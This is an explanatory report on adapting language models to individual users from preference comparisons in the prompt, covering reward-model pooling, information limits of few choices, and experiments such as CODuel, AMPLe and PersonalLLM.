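# Adapting a language model to one user from a few comparisons in the prompt

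## What does it mean to learn a user's preferences from comparisons in the prompt?

A large language model generates text that continues a prompt, the text a user or developer supplies. One way to adapt its answers to a particular person is to include a few of that person's past choices in the prompt. Each choice, called a comparison or preference pair, consists of a question, two candidate answers, and a mark on the answer the person preferred. The model then answers a new question, and if the method works, the answer suits this person better than a standard one would. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, do not change. Researchers have studied the technique mostly on simulated users and on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so its value for real people is less certain.

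Suppose a prompt holds these three comparisons from one user:

| Past question | Answer A | Answer B | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I keep basil alive indoors? | 30 words: a sunny sill, water when the soil is dry | 330 words on light, soil, drainage and pests | A |
| Why is the sky blue? | 430 words on the physics of scattering and its discovery | 30 words: air scatters blue light more than red | B |
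| Which wine goes with salmon? | 10 words naming two wines | 210 words surveying regions and styles | A |

The prompt ends with a new question about how to get red wine out of a carpet. A model that had learned that this user prefers short answers would reply in a sentence or two (blot the stain, then dab it with cold water and a little washing-up liquid) and leave out the chemistry of tannins. If asked which of two answers this user would choose, it would pick the short one. It doesn't matter that an earlier question also mentioned wine. The model needs the marks showing which answers the user chose, because if the user had chosen the other answer in every row, the prompt would contain the same questions and answers but the right reply would be a long one.

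### Learning without a change of weights

This kind of adaptation is a form of in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights through further training.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyses a simple case. Each answer is a list of numerical features, and each comparison is the difference between its two answers, with a label of +1 if the person chose the second answer and −1 if they chose the first. A single simplified layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, multiplies each difference by its label, averages the results, and measures how well that average lines up with the difference between two new answers. Training fixes how the layer measures this, and the person's taste enters only through the prompt.

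In this example, the only feature is length, measured in hundreds of words. In the table, answer B is longer than answer A by 3, then shorter by 4, then longer by 2. Multiplying these differences by the labels gives −3, −4 and −2, which average −3. If the fixed weight is 0.5 and the second of two new answers is 100 words longer than the first, the score is −3 × 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance that the user prefers the longer answer. If all three labels are reversed, that chance is 82%. A full-size language model may not compute anything this simple, because it isn't given a list of features and must work out from raw text which answer carries which label.

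### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Ordinary preference training also starts from comparisons, but it pools them across many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a chat model to human judgements, developers collect choices from many annotators and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score meant to reflect how much people would like it. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. They use comparisons because people find comparing answers easier than grading them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better.

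The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scores of 100 and 50, which give the same prediction as scores of 50 and 0.

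The reward model learns to score responses from the annotator's choices. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average penalty across comparisons, where the penalty for each is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

### What pooling does to opposite tastes

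The formula allows for inconsistent choices, since even a clear favourite sometimes loses. But a pooled reward model has no input that identifies the annotator, so it can't distinguish disagreement between two people from inconsistency in one person.

Suppose half the annotators always prefer a short answer to a long one and the other half always prefer the long one. A score gap of 1 in either direction gives an average loss of 0.81 (the mean of 0.31 and 1.31), while a gap of zero gives 0.69. The best fit is therefore zero, and the reward model rates the two answers as equally good even though every annotator had a firm preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. With this uneven split, the best-fitting gap is about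 0.4 in favour of directness, and a language model trained towards high scores will lean towards directness for everybody, including the 40%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the options, pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. This can favour an answer that nobody ranks first. Suppose a question has four possible answers: two sentences, a clear paragraph, a clumsy paragraph and a full page. A user who wants brevity ranks them in that order. A user who wants detail puts the full page first, then the clear paragraph, the clumsy paragraph and the two sentences. The users disagree on every pair except one, because both prefer the clear paragraph to the clumsy one. The clear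 paragraph's average chance of winning is two-thirds, against one-half for each user's favourite, so the pooled model ranks it top and gives both users their second choice every time.

A second choice is often good enough, but some users can have much more at stake than others, and a comparison records only which answer a person chose, not how much the choice mattered. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority benefits slightly, while poorer students lose advice they depend on to afford college.

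Poddar and colleagues measured how much pooling users' choices hurts prediction in a deliberately extreme setting. They built two synthetic users, which are simulated people whose choices come from a scoring rule or a language model. One always chose the more helpful of two answers and the other always chose the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. Pooled reward models predicted the choices no better than chance, with 49.84% correct for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 47.17% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Versions that also took in a few of the user's own comparisons, compressed into a vector, reached 74.75% and 76.41%. The filtering all but guarantees the pooled models' poor result, since no single ranking can match the choices of two users who disagree on every pair. The improvement is more informative because it shows that a few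 choices were enough to tell these two users apart much of the time.

Disagreements can also come from errors in judgment rather than differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may pick a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or favor a confident answer that is wrong. A system that closely follows one person's choices will reproduce these errors too.

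### Two tasks and how to measure them

The remedy is to let the score depend on the person. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as a function of the prompt, the answer and the user, whereas a pooled reward model uses only the prompt and the answer. A model that computes a score from all three is called a personalised reward model. In the method this report covers, a short list of the user's past comparisons represents the user. Researchers then set the model one of two tasks.

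In the prediction task, the model receives a user's past comparisons and a new question with two finished answers, and predicts which answer the user would choose. Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons it predicts correctly. Guessing yields 50%, but a model with no information about the individual user can score much higher. Poddar and colleagues also simulated two users who agreed on their favourite and least favourite animals and differed only on the two in between. A pooled GPT-2 reward model, which couldn't tell the users apart, scored 94.92%. A personalised model with 90% accuracy on the same data would do worse than this, so a personalised model's accuracy is most informative alongside a pooled model's accuracy on the same comparisons.

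In the writing task, the model has to write an answer the user will like, rather than choose between finished ones. The usual metric is the win rate. A judge sees pairs of answers to the same question, one from the method being tested and one from a rival, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the tested method's answer. A win rate of 50% means the method does as well as its rival, so the same method will tend to have a higher win rate against a weaker rival.

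Results also depend on the judge. For synthetic users, this is normally a second language model, called an LLM judge, which is given a persona (a short written description of the user) and picks the answer that such a person would prefer. LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presented each pair in both orders and discarded cases in which the verdict changed. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to adapt to comparisons in its prompt. It reported an average win rate over an unpersonalised model of 87% with synthetic users, and of about 70% in a study in which 50 people judged the answers. The two win rates are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with another model's interpretation of a persona rather than with a person's own preferences.

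### What else a prompt may hold about a user

Comparisons are one kind of personal information that a developer can put in a prompt. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates explicit preferences, which people state, from implicit ones, which a system has to infer from a person's writing, demographic details or behaviour. It counts comparisons as behaviour, along with ratings and clicks.

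For the user with the stained carpet, an explicit preference would be an instruction such as "keep answers under fifty words". The model doesn't need to infer the preference, and such an instruction is usually the better guide when it exists. But people often do not give one. Guan and colleagues note that they may be reluctant to, may find the preference hard to put into words, or may not know they have it. A comparison takes less effort, since the user only has to react to two texts, but it is ambiguous because the choice comes without a reason.

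A demographic fact, such as that the user is a 34-year-old nurse, lets a system guess her preferences only from what other nurses or people her age tend to like. A sample of her writing shows how she expresses herself, which may differ from what she wants to read; someone who sends terse emails can still want a full explanation of a medical result. A saved memory, such as a note that she rents a flat with a wool carpet, might change the content of a good answer, but it doesn't record her judgment of any answer. Xie and colleagues therefore treat user memories as a separate class of technique that works without preference feedback. Guan and colleagues use "preference memory" more broadly, for everything a system stores about a person's tastes, including comparisons.

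If a prompt contains both a persona and a set of comparisons, a good result does not show that the model learned anything from the comparisons.

### Why developers want the method, and where it came from

The appeal of learning from comparisons in the prompt is largely practical. New users arrive all the time and existing users keep producing new feedback, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that a personalised reward model must infer a person's tastes from a few past choices, without retraining for each user. Fine-tuning separate weights for every person takes a lot of computation, which has to be repeated as tastes shift, and a model fitted to so little data may learn chance patterns in it. Compressing the comparisons into a vector takes less computation but can lose detail. A developer could also train one reward model for each known type of user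 but, as Sun and colleagues point out, would then have to fix the types in advance and train again for anyone who fits none of them.

When the comparisons are in the prompt, all users can share one model, and the service only has to store text for each of them. Gârbacea considers this especially attractive where a service cannot keep separate parameters for each user. She cautions that a long history has to be shortened to fit the prompt, and that a prompt can steer surface behaviour more easily than underlying patterns of reasoning. Xie and colleagues add that processing the extra text takes more computation.

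The approach emerged in 2023 and 2024. Zhao, Dang and Grover developed Group Preference Optimization to predict how groups of people answer survey questions. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the Preference Pretrained Transformer on a toy problem with four possible responses and no large language model. Singh and colleagues applied the approach to open-ended questions in 2025.

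The phrase "in-context preference learning" has a second meaning, which can mislead anyone searching the literature. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a method of training simulated robots. A language model writes six candidate reward functions as code, a robot trains on each, and a person watches the resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. Those choices go back into the prompt, the model writes six new functions, and the cycle runs five times. The choices specify a task that is hard to define in code, such as making a humanoid figure jump like a human. The method does not try to suit answers to the person who made the choices.

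## How much can a few comparisons reveal about a user?

A model has to infer a user's taste from the user's choices. Singh and colleagues, who trained the FSPO model, point out that N two-way choices provide N bits, enough to distinguish up to 2^N kinds of user. By this count, four comparisons could distinguish up to 16 kinds of user, and eight could distinguish up to 256.

That number is an upper bound because it counts every pattern of labels that could appear. A set of comparisons would reach it only if each pair tested something the other pairs did not, users split evenly on it, and every user always chose according to their own taste.

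### The information in one choice

Suppose eight comparisons each test a separate two-way preference, such as short or long, or formal or casual, and each choice matches the user's taste 80% of the time, independently of the others. The eight labels can form 256 patterns, each describing a different set of preferences. Anyone who takes the labels at face value will get any one preference right 80% of the time, but all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8^8).

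Information theory turns this into a limit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a choice matches the user's taste with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

If a user's choice matches their true preference with probability p, it carries at most one bit of information when p is 1 and none when p is 0.5. When p is 0.8, the limit is about 0.28 bits, so eight choices carry at most about 2.2 bits. Separating K equally likely kinds of user takes log₂ K bits, which is about 2.3 bits for five kinds, so eight such choices cannot reliably separate even five.

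| Choices that match the user's taste | Most bits per choice | Most bits in eight choices | Equally likely kinds of user this could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 256 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 4.2 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 1.2 |

Most real sets of pairs fall short of these figures. If nine in ten users share a taste on some quality, a choice that is 80% reliable provides only about 0.10 bits, because it mostly confirms what anyone would have guessed. Two pairs that test the same quality also provide overlapping information.

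The limit applies to learning many qualities of a user's taste at once. A few comparisons can still settle one broad quality quite well, and a useful answer may depend on only one. For example, if the only open question is whether the user wants short or long answers, going with the majority of their choices is correct 80% of the time after one pair, 90% after three, 94% after five and 97% after seven.

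### How often people repeat their own choices

The 80% in these examples is close to what one small measurement implies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to facts about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

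How often people repeat a choice can be used to estimate how often their choices match their taste. If each choice independently matches a fixed taste with probability 0.8, a person will match it twice with probability 0.64 and miss it twice with probability 0.04. The two choices agree in both cases, so the person will repeat a choice 68% of the time. By the same calculation, "much better" choices match the person's taste about 85% of the time and "slightly better" ones about 71%, which is roughly 0.38 and 0.13 bits of information per choice. A strong preference therefore gives a system about three times as much information as a slight one, but an ordinary preference label doesn't distinguish them. The researchers reached a similar practical conclusion and used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

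If 80% is about right, even a method with perfect knowledge of a user's taste would predict only about 80% of the user's pairwise choices.

But 75 comparisons leave a wide margin of error. If they are treated as independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a reliability of 69% to 88%. Participants who remembered their first choices would raise the rate. The rating scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so some of the 24 failures to repeat may have been ties rather than reversals.

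People seem more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in the reverse order. Their overall similarity ratings matched in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point. A one-point shift matters little on a similarity scale, but a small change of mind about two nearly equal answers reverses a preference label.

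The calculation also assumes that people have a fixed taste and only occasionally choose against it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other studies they cite found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference that more comparisons will help to establish, but collecting more labels from someone who has no preference reveals nothing. They acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, especially when one answer is clearly better.

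### Which quality did the user want?

Even a perfectly consistent user's choices may not reveal the reason behind them. The user with the stained carpet chose the shorter answer all three times. Suppose the shorter answer was also the one without jargon in every pair. A user who wants brevity and a user who wants plain words would then make identical choices. Every choice is equally probable under both explanations, so even a thousand such pairs would not change the odds between them.

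A comparison can help show whether a user prefers brevity or plain words if each answer has only one of those qualities. Suppose the system offers a short answer full of jargon and a long one in plain words, and users choose the answer that fits their preference 80% of the time. A user who wants brevity then picks the short answer with probability 0.8, and a user who wants plain words picks it with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 4. If the user picks the short answer, even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of brevity. After three such choices, the odds are 64 to 1. If one of the three goes the other way, they are only 4 to 1.

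The user may also want both qualities. A pair that sets brevity against plain words is then a toss-up, and only pairs that vary one quality at a time show that both matter:

| Pair on offer | Wants brevity only | Wants plain words only | Wants both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain, or long and technical | Short and plain | Short and plain | Short and plain |
| Short and technical, or long and plain | Short and technical | Long and plain | No preference |
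| Short and plain, or long and plain | Short and plain | No preference | Short and plain |
| Short and plain, or short and technical | No preference | Short and plain | Short and plain |

Asking the same question twice does not help here. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about annotators who rate answers for helpfulness. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable on a repeat test, even if the researchers meant something else by the word.

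Answers written in different styles usually differ in several ways at once. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had a language model answer mathematics questions in six teaching styles. Answers in one style, a concise cheat-sheet, had a median length of 107 words, compared with 147 to 169 for the other styles, but they also used bullet points and left out analogies and encouragement. A student who picks the cheat-sheet might like any of these features. In comparisons with the same student and the same two styles, the simulated students leaned only slightly towards shorter answers, which suggests that word count alone explained little of their preference.

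### What other users' choices add

So far we have assumed that every kind of user is equally likely. A system that has served other people can do better by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for a new user's tastes before that user has chosen anything. If nine in ten earlier users wanted detailed answers, giving a new user detail will be right 90% of the time without any comparisons.

Users with an uncommon preference have to make more choices before the system should adapt to them. If one user in ten wants brevity, the odds that a new user does are 1 to 9. One choice of a short answer, at 80% reliability, raises the odds to 4 to 9, so the system should still give detail. A second raises them to 16 to 9, so the system should switch to short answers. If only one user in a hundred wanted brevity, the switch would take four such choices in a row.

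A prior can also record which tastes go together. If most people who dislike jargon also like worked examples, evidence of one is some evidence of the other. This doesn't solve the attribution problem, because the system is guessing from other people's reasons. If earlier users who preferred short, plain answers usually did so for their length, the system will guess that a new user did too. If the new user actually wanted plain words, more pairs in which the shorter answer is also the plainer one would never correct the guess.

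Puech and colleagues measured how much a prior helps, using simulated students who arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two of the six teaching styles, which also include rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, analogies and step-by-step coaching. The language model gpt-6-luna plays the student from a written profile and chooses between the two answers. This is a duelling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly shows two options, observes only which one wins, and is penalised for every poor option it shows. The penalty, called regret, is the total amount by which the two answers fall short of the student's best available answer. The study scores each method by the share of avoidable regret it removes. Showing random pairs scores 0, and always showing the student's two best styles would score 100.

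The proposed method, CODuel, is a statistical procedure that chooses among six fixed instructions. It doesn't put comparisons into a language model's prompt, so its results show what information the choices contain rather than what a language model would infer from them. CODuel describes each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh is the weight the student gives to how well a style suits the question, which another model rates. After each session, CODuel updates its estimate of the whole student population, including how widely students differ. It uses that estimate as the starting point for a new student and revises the student's numbers after each choice.

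CODuel scored 48, 44 and 46 on three groups of 350 simulated students, whose topics and profiles were not used to design it. Without a prior from earlier students, the same learner scored 30, 27 and 28. The prior helped more as more students passed through, lowering avoidable regret by 14% to 16% among the first quarter of students and by 27% to 31% among the last quarter. A reference method that described each student with the same seven numbers, but set them with hindsight, scored 81 to 85. With the prior and 24 choices per student, CODuel therefore achieved a little over half of what that description allowed, although its score includes the early questions, when it was still learning.

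It is hard to learn a student's preferences from a few comparisons, partly because students wanted different things for different questions. A student may want a proof for a "why" question and a worked example for a calculation. Variation between questions within one student's session made up 41% to 57% of all the variation in preferences, though some of this came from the simulated student's sensitivity to the order of the answers. A few choices about definitions may therefore reveal little about what the same student wants for a calculation.

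#### When a prior misleads

A prior that consists mainly of an average can make results worse. HierTS, an existing method that learns an average taste from earlier users and starts each new user near it, scored 23 on one of the three groups, below the 30 achieved without sharing information between users. On the other two groups it scored 37 and 38, well above the results without sharing. The low-scoring group came from eight hand-written profiles that differed sharply. Lasting differences between profiles accounted for 50% of the variation in preferences in that group, compared with 30% and 35% in the other two, so the average described few of its students.

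CODuel's population model helped because it captured how far people stray from the average. When Puech and colleagues replaced it with a single narrow type, avoidable regret rose by 9% to 30% across the three groups. During development, a single bell curve with a realistic spread did as well as the full model, which has several clusters. A wide spread makes the learner move away from the average sooner when a student's choices go against it.

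Detailed knowledge of past users may also fail to help with new ones. The researchers built a reference that had the preferences of the eight development profiles built in and could identify which profile a student had. It scored 54 on new topics with those profiles, and between 23 and 33 when the students were also new.

CODuel has a safeguard for populations whose members have little in common. It uses the prior only while the prior has predicted earlier students' choices better than starting without one. In a numerical simulation where users shared no structure, the prior raised avoidable regret by 13% without the safeguard and made no measurable difference with it. The safeguard relies on completed sessions as a group, so it cannot detect that the current student is an exception. Results also varied by type of student. CODuel scored 61 on a humanities graduate who liked to be asked questions,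 but 29 on a student retaking a failed course, which still beat the 25 scored by CoLSTIM, an existing method that learns each user separately.

No real students took part. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students and agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The simulated student agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%. Two choices sampled from the simulated student for the same pair matched about 70% of the time, close to the 68% for real people choosing between answers to their own questions. This suggests that the simulation's inconsistency is realistic, but its preferences may still differ from those of real students.

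### Choosing which pairs to show

A system that can choose which pairs a user compares can pick informative ones. In a guessing game, the best question rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) apply the same idea to learning a user's preferences in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*.

Their method, AMPLe, assumes that a user's taste is a set of weights on known attributes, such as 0.2 for harmlessness, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for humour. Existing scoring models grade each answer on each attribute, and the user is assumed to prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. All sets of weights start out equally likely. In each round, the method looks for the pair of answers between which the user's choice is closest to 50–50 under the current probabilities. After the user chooses, it multiplies the probability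 of every set of weights that agrees with the choice by 1 − γ, and of every set that disagrees by γ, where γ is between 0 and 0.5. With γ at 0.2, this is the 4-to-1 update from the jargon example. Because γ is above zero, one mistaken choice makes the true weights less likely without ruling them out. A separate language model, trained to follow such weights, then writes answers using the most probable set.

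The size of AMPLe's update doesn't depend on how far apart the two answers are. The paper shows why this matters with an example in which a user's weights on two attributes are 0.1 and 0.9. In almost every available pair, one answer is worse on the first attribute and equal on the second, so every user rejects it and the choice reveals nothing. The only other pair separates users whose first weight is below 0.2 from everyone else. AMPLe's update ignores the uninformative pairs and correctly places the first weight below 0.2. The usual update, based on the Bradley–Terry formula, treats each rejection as slight evidence that the user cares strongly about the first attribute. If it assumes the user is less reliable than they really are, these small shifts add up. With about twenty uninformative pairs for each informative one, the estimate moves to weights of 1 and 0, nearly the opposite of the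 truth, and more data of the same kind doesn't improve it.

In experiments with simulated users, well-chosen pairs saved many comparisons. The table shows how often the estimated weights gave the wrong prediction on a task about summaries, using AMPLe's update throughout:

| Choices so far | Random pairs, no mistaken choices | Selected pairs, no mistaken choices | Random pairs, noisy user | Selected pairs, noisy user |
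|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0% | 1.2% | 21.8% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

The noisy user would choose against their own weights on about 23% of the available pairs, which is close to the 20% implied by the repeat test with real people. For this user, ten selected pairs did about as well as a hundred random ones. After ten rounds, answers written from the selected-pair estimates beat those written from the random-pair estimates in 76% of simulated judgments. Selected pairs did worse than random ones when the estimate used to select them was poor. With the usual update and ten choices from the noisy user, selected pairs led to 24% wrong predictions, compared with 14% for random pairs.

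These conditions favoured the method. The attributes were known in advance, the user's taste never changed, and the figures in the table come from a single prompt with 1,000 candidate pairs. Oh and colleagues also picked true weights that many of the available pairs could help to estimate. The method kept its lead with other weights and with a new prompt in every round, but new prompts made all the estimates less accurate.

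Puech and colleagues found a much smaller gain from choosing pairs carefully. CODuel will show a less suitable pair now if the student's choice is likely to improve later answers. During development, this lowered avoidable regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The two studies used different measures. AMPLe's experiments measured how many choices the method needed and did not count the quality of the answers shown along the way, while CODuel is penalized for every unsuitable answer a student has to read. The two styles that look best are also often nearly tied, so comparing them is already fairly informative.

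A pair near 50–50 has another drawback with real people. As the estimate improves, the pairs that still divide the plausible weights are increasingly ones on which the user has only a slight preference, and people repeated slight preferences just 59% of the time. AMPLe's simulated users also made more mistakes on close pairs, and selection still helped them, but neither study tested selection on real people's choices.

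## Can a model adapt from comparisons without being trained to?

CODuel and AMPLe interpret a user's choices with purpose-built statistical procedures. A developer can skip these procedures by pasting the comparisons into the prompt of a released language model and letting it infer the user's taste. The models tested so far, from 2024 and 2025, learn only a little about the user this way. Some of the improvement in their responses comes from copying well-written examples, which would help with any user.

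### Writing the prompt

The prompt in *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) lists a user's past questions, each followed by a "liked response" and a "disliked response". It ends with an instruction to write something similar to the liked responses and dissimilar from the disliked ones, followed by the new question. A shorter version leaves out the disliked responses.

For the user with the stained carpet, the shorter version would contain 70 words of answers about basil, the sky and wine. It wouldn't show that the user had rejected longer answers, so the model would have to detect that these are unusually brief. The full version shows the contrast but adds 970 words in the style the user rejected, so a model that tends to imitate its prompt could do worse with it.

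In other formats, the model works out how the examples differ before it writes. *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024) pairs a positive example with a negative one and has the model analyse the characteristics of both. If nobody has rejected an answer, a language model can generate the negative example, since its default style is often mechanical and impersonal. Such a pair shows how the user's favourite differs from typical model output, but the user didn't choose between the two.

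When the task is to predict which answer a person will choose, a model could learn to pick the first one if the liked answer always comes first in the examples, as it does in the format Zollo and colleagues used. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by choosing examples in which the person had picked the first answer about as often as the second. Neither study compared different orders of the same pairs, so they don't show whether the most relevant pair should come first or last.

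### The PersonalLLM experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested which answers to include. They collected 10,402 open-ended questions and had eight models answer each one, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ten existing reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1, and the score that user i gives to answer y to question x is a weighted sum:

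Rᵢ(x, y) = w₁ RM₁(x, y) + w₂ RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀ RM₁₀(x, y)

The researchers drew the weights for 1,000 test users from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares of a whole. With the setting they chose, at least 70% of a user's weight falls on a single reward model on average, so users differ mainly in which reward model dominates. Users disagreed enough that one answer won a majority of them on only about half the test questions. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble real people.

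Each user came with one new question. The researchers retrieved the five past questions most similar to it and, for each, took the answers that the user scored highest and lowest of the eight. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model with its weights unchanged, then wrote an answer with one, three or five of these examples in its prompt. The user's own formula scored the result, so the experiment needed no LLM judge. There were four ways of presenting the examples, plus a baseline with none:

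| Examples in the prompt | What could raise the user's score |
|---|---|
| Winners and losers, correctly labelled | Copying good answers, or learning from the contrast |
| Winners only | Copying good answers, or learning the user's taste |
| Losers only, labelled as disliked | Avoiding what the user dislikes, or copying good answers despite the label |
| Losers only, labelled as liked | Copying good answers, since the label misstates the user's taste |

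Showing only winners worked best. Surprisingly, every kind of example beat having none, even when the prompt labelled the user's least favourite answers as winners. Zollo and colleagues point out that all eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model being prompted. Even a user's least favourite answer could therefore be a useful example of how to answer well.

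So an improvement over an unassisted model does not show that the model learned the user's taste. The advantage of winners over losers is also ambiguous, because the simulated users shared some tastes. They tended to like answers with educational value and dislike very formal ones, so an answer that one user ranked first would often have pleased others too. Giving the model a different user's winners would have helped separate personal taste from general quality, but the experiment did not test this.

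The two conditions with only losers provide better evidence that labels matter. Both used the same example answers, and the model did better when the prompt marked them as disliked. Pure imitation would have produced the same result both times. But many users would probably find a user's lowest-scoring answer weak, so moving away from it could raise the score without any personal adaptation. A later section describes a more direct test, which reverses the user's choices and keeps both answers in the prompt.

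#### Can rejected answers help?

Adding rejected answers to the preferred ones made the results worse. Zollo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could mimic good answers but could not fully use the contrast between good and bad ones. The rejected answers also doubled the amount of example text. With answers of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), five pairs can take up 5,120 tokens, half of them from answers the user ranked last.

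Negative examples may be more useful when the prompt explains what is wrong with them. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues start with fewer than ten examples per user and repeatedly add the model's own failed attempts, each with an explanation of how it misses the user's style. They report favourable win rates without changing the model's weights. The model's own attempts show how its usual output differs from what the user wants, whereas a rejected answer from another model may contain a mistake this model would never make.

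A developer may also want the model to imitate the user. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared models' output with text the users had written. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, simple in-context learning beat every method that used a personalised reward model to guide the writing. At 7 billion parameters, it beat the best of those methods by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Copying a user's wording raises this score, so ROUGE-1 is a better test for a tool that drafts emails in the user's voice than for one that explains things the user does not know.

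### Choosing past questions

Zollo and colleagues first picked the user's past questions that were most similar to the new one, but a new user may never have asked anything similar. In a second experiment, they therefore gave each test user a history of five random questions. They added a database of 10,000 earlier simulated users with 50 questions each, found the 20 whose choices most resembled the test user's, and took three examples on similar topics from those users' histories. With the best way of matching users, Llama 3's answers scored slightly higher with these examples than with the test user's own off-topic ones.

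The best method for finding similar users represented each answer as a list of numbers and averaged the differences between a user's chosen and rejected answers. Rejected answers were thus useful for matching users, even though they had not helped in the prompt. The small gain could mean that a similar user's taste is a good substitute for the test user's own, or that a strong answer on the right topic is easier to copy.

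A search for similar questions can also return the wrong evidence. For the carpet stain, it might return the comparison about wine and salmon because both questions mention wine, although the basil comparison is just as informative about length. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) describes a similar failure with stored facts about users. A user from Northeast China asks what to eat to recover after skiing, and the search returns notes about a fat-loss diet but not the user's home region, which should have shaped the advice. In that benchmark, models did no better with retrieved fragments of a user's past than with no information about the user.

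Personal information in the prompt can even make answers less popular. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people chose among several models' responses to the same prompt. Adding information about the person to the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) lowered the odds that they chose the model's answer by about 20% compared with the generic version.

### Predicting real annotators' choices

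Asking a model to predict a choice removes much of the benefit of imitation, because the model can't score higher by writing better prose. He and colleagues tried this with 32 trained annotators, who judged pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both and could also say they were neutral. For each annotator and task, the researchers set aside 40 judgements as possible examples and tested the models on another 60. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all as released.

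With three possible labels, random guessing is right 33% of the time. The table gives average accuracy across the four models; the rows with examples also average over prompts with one, two, four and eight of them:

| What the prompt held about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and a log of clicks and reading times | 45.7% | 49.2% |
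| Past choices and the annotator's spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

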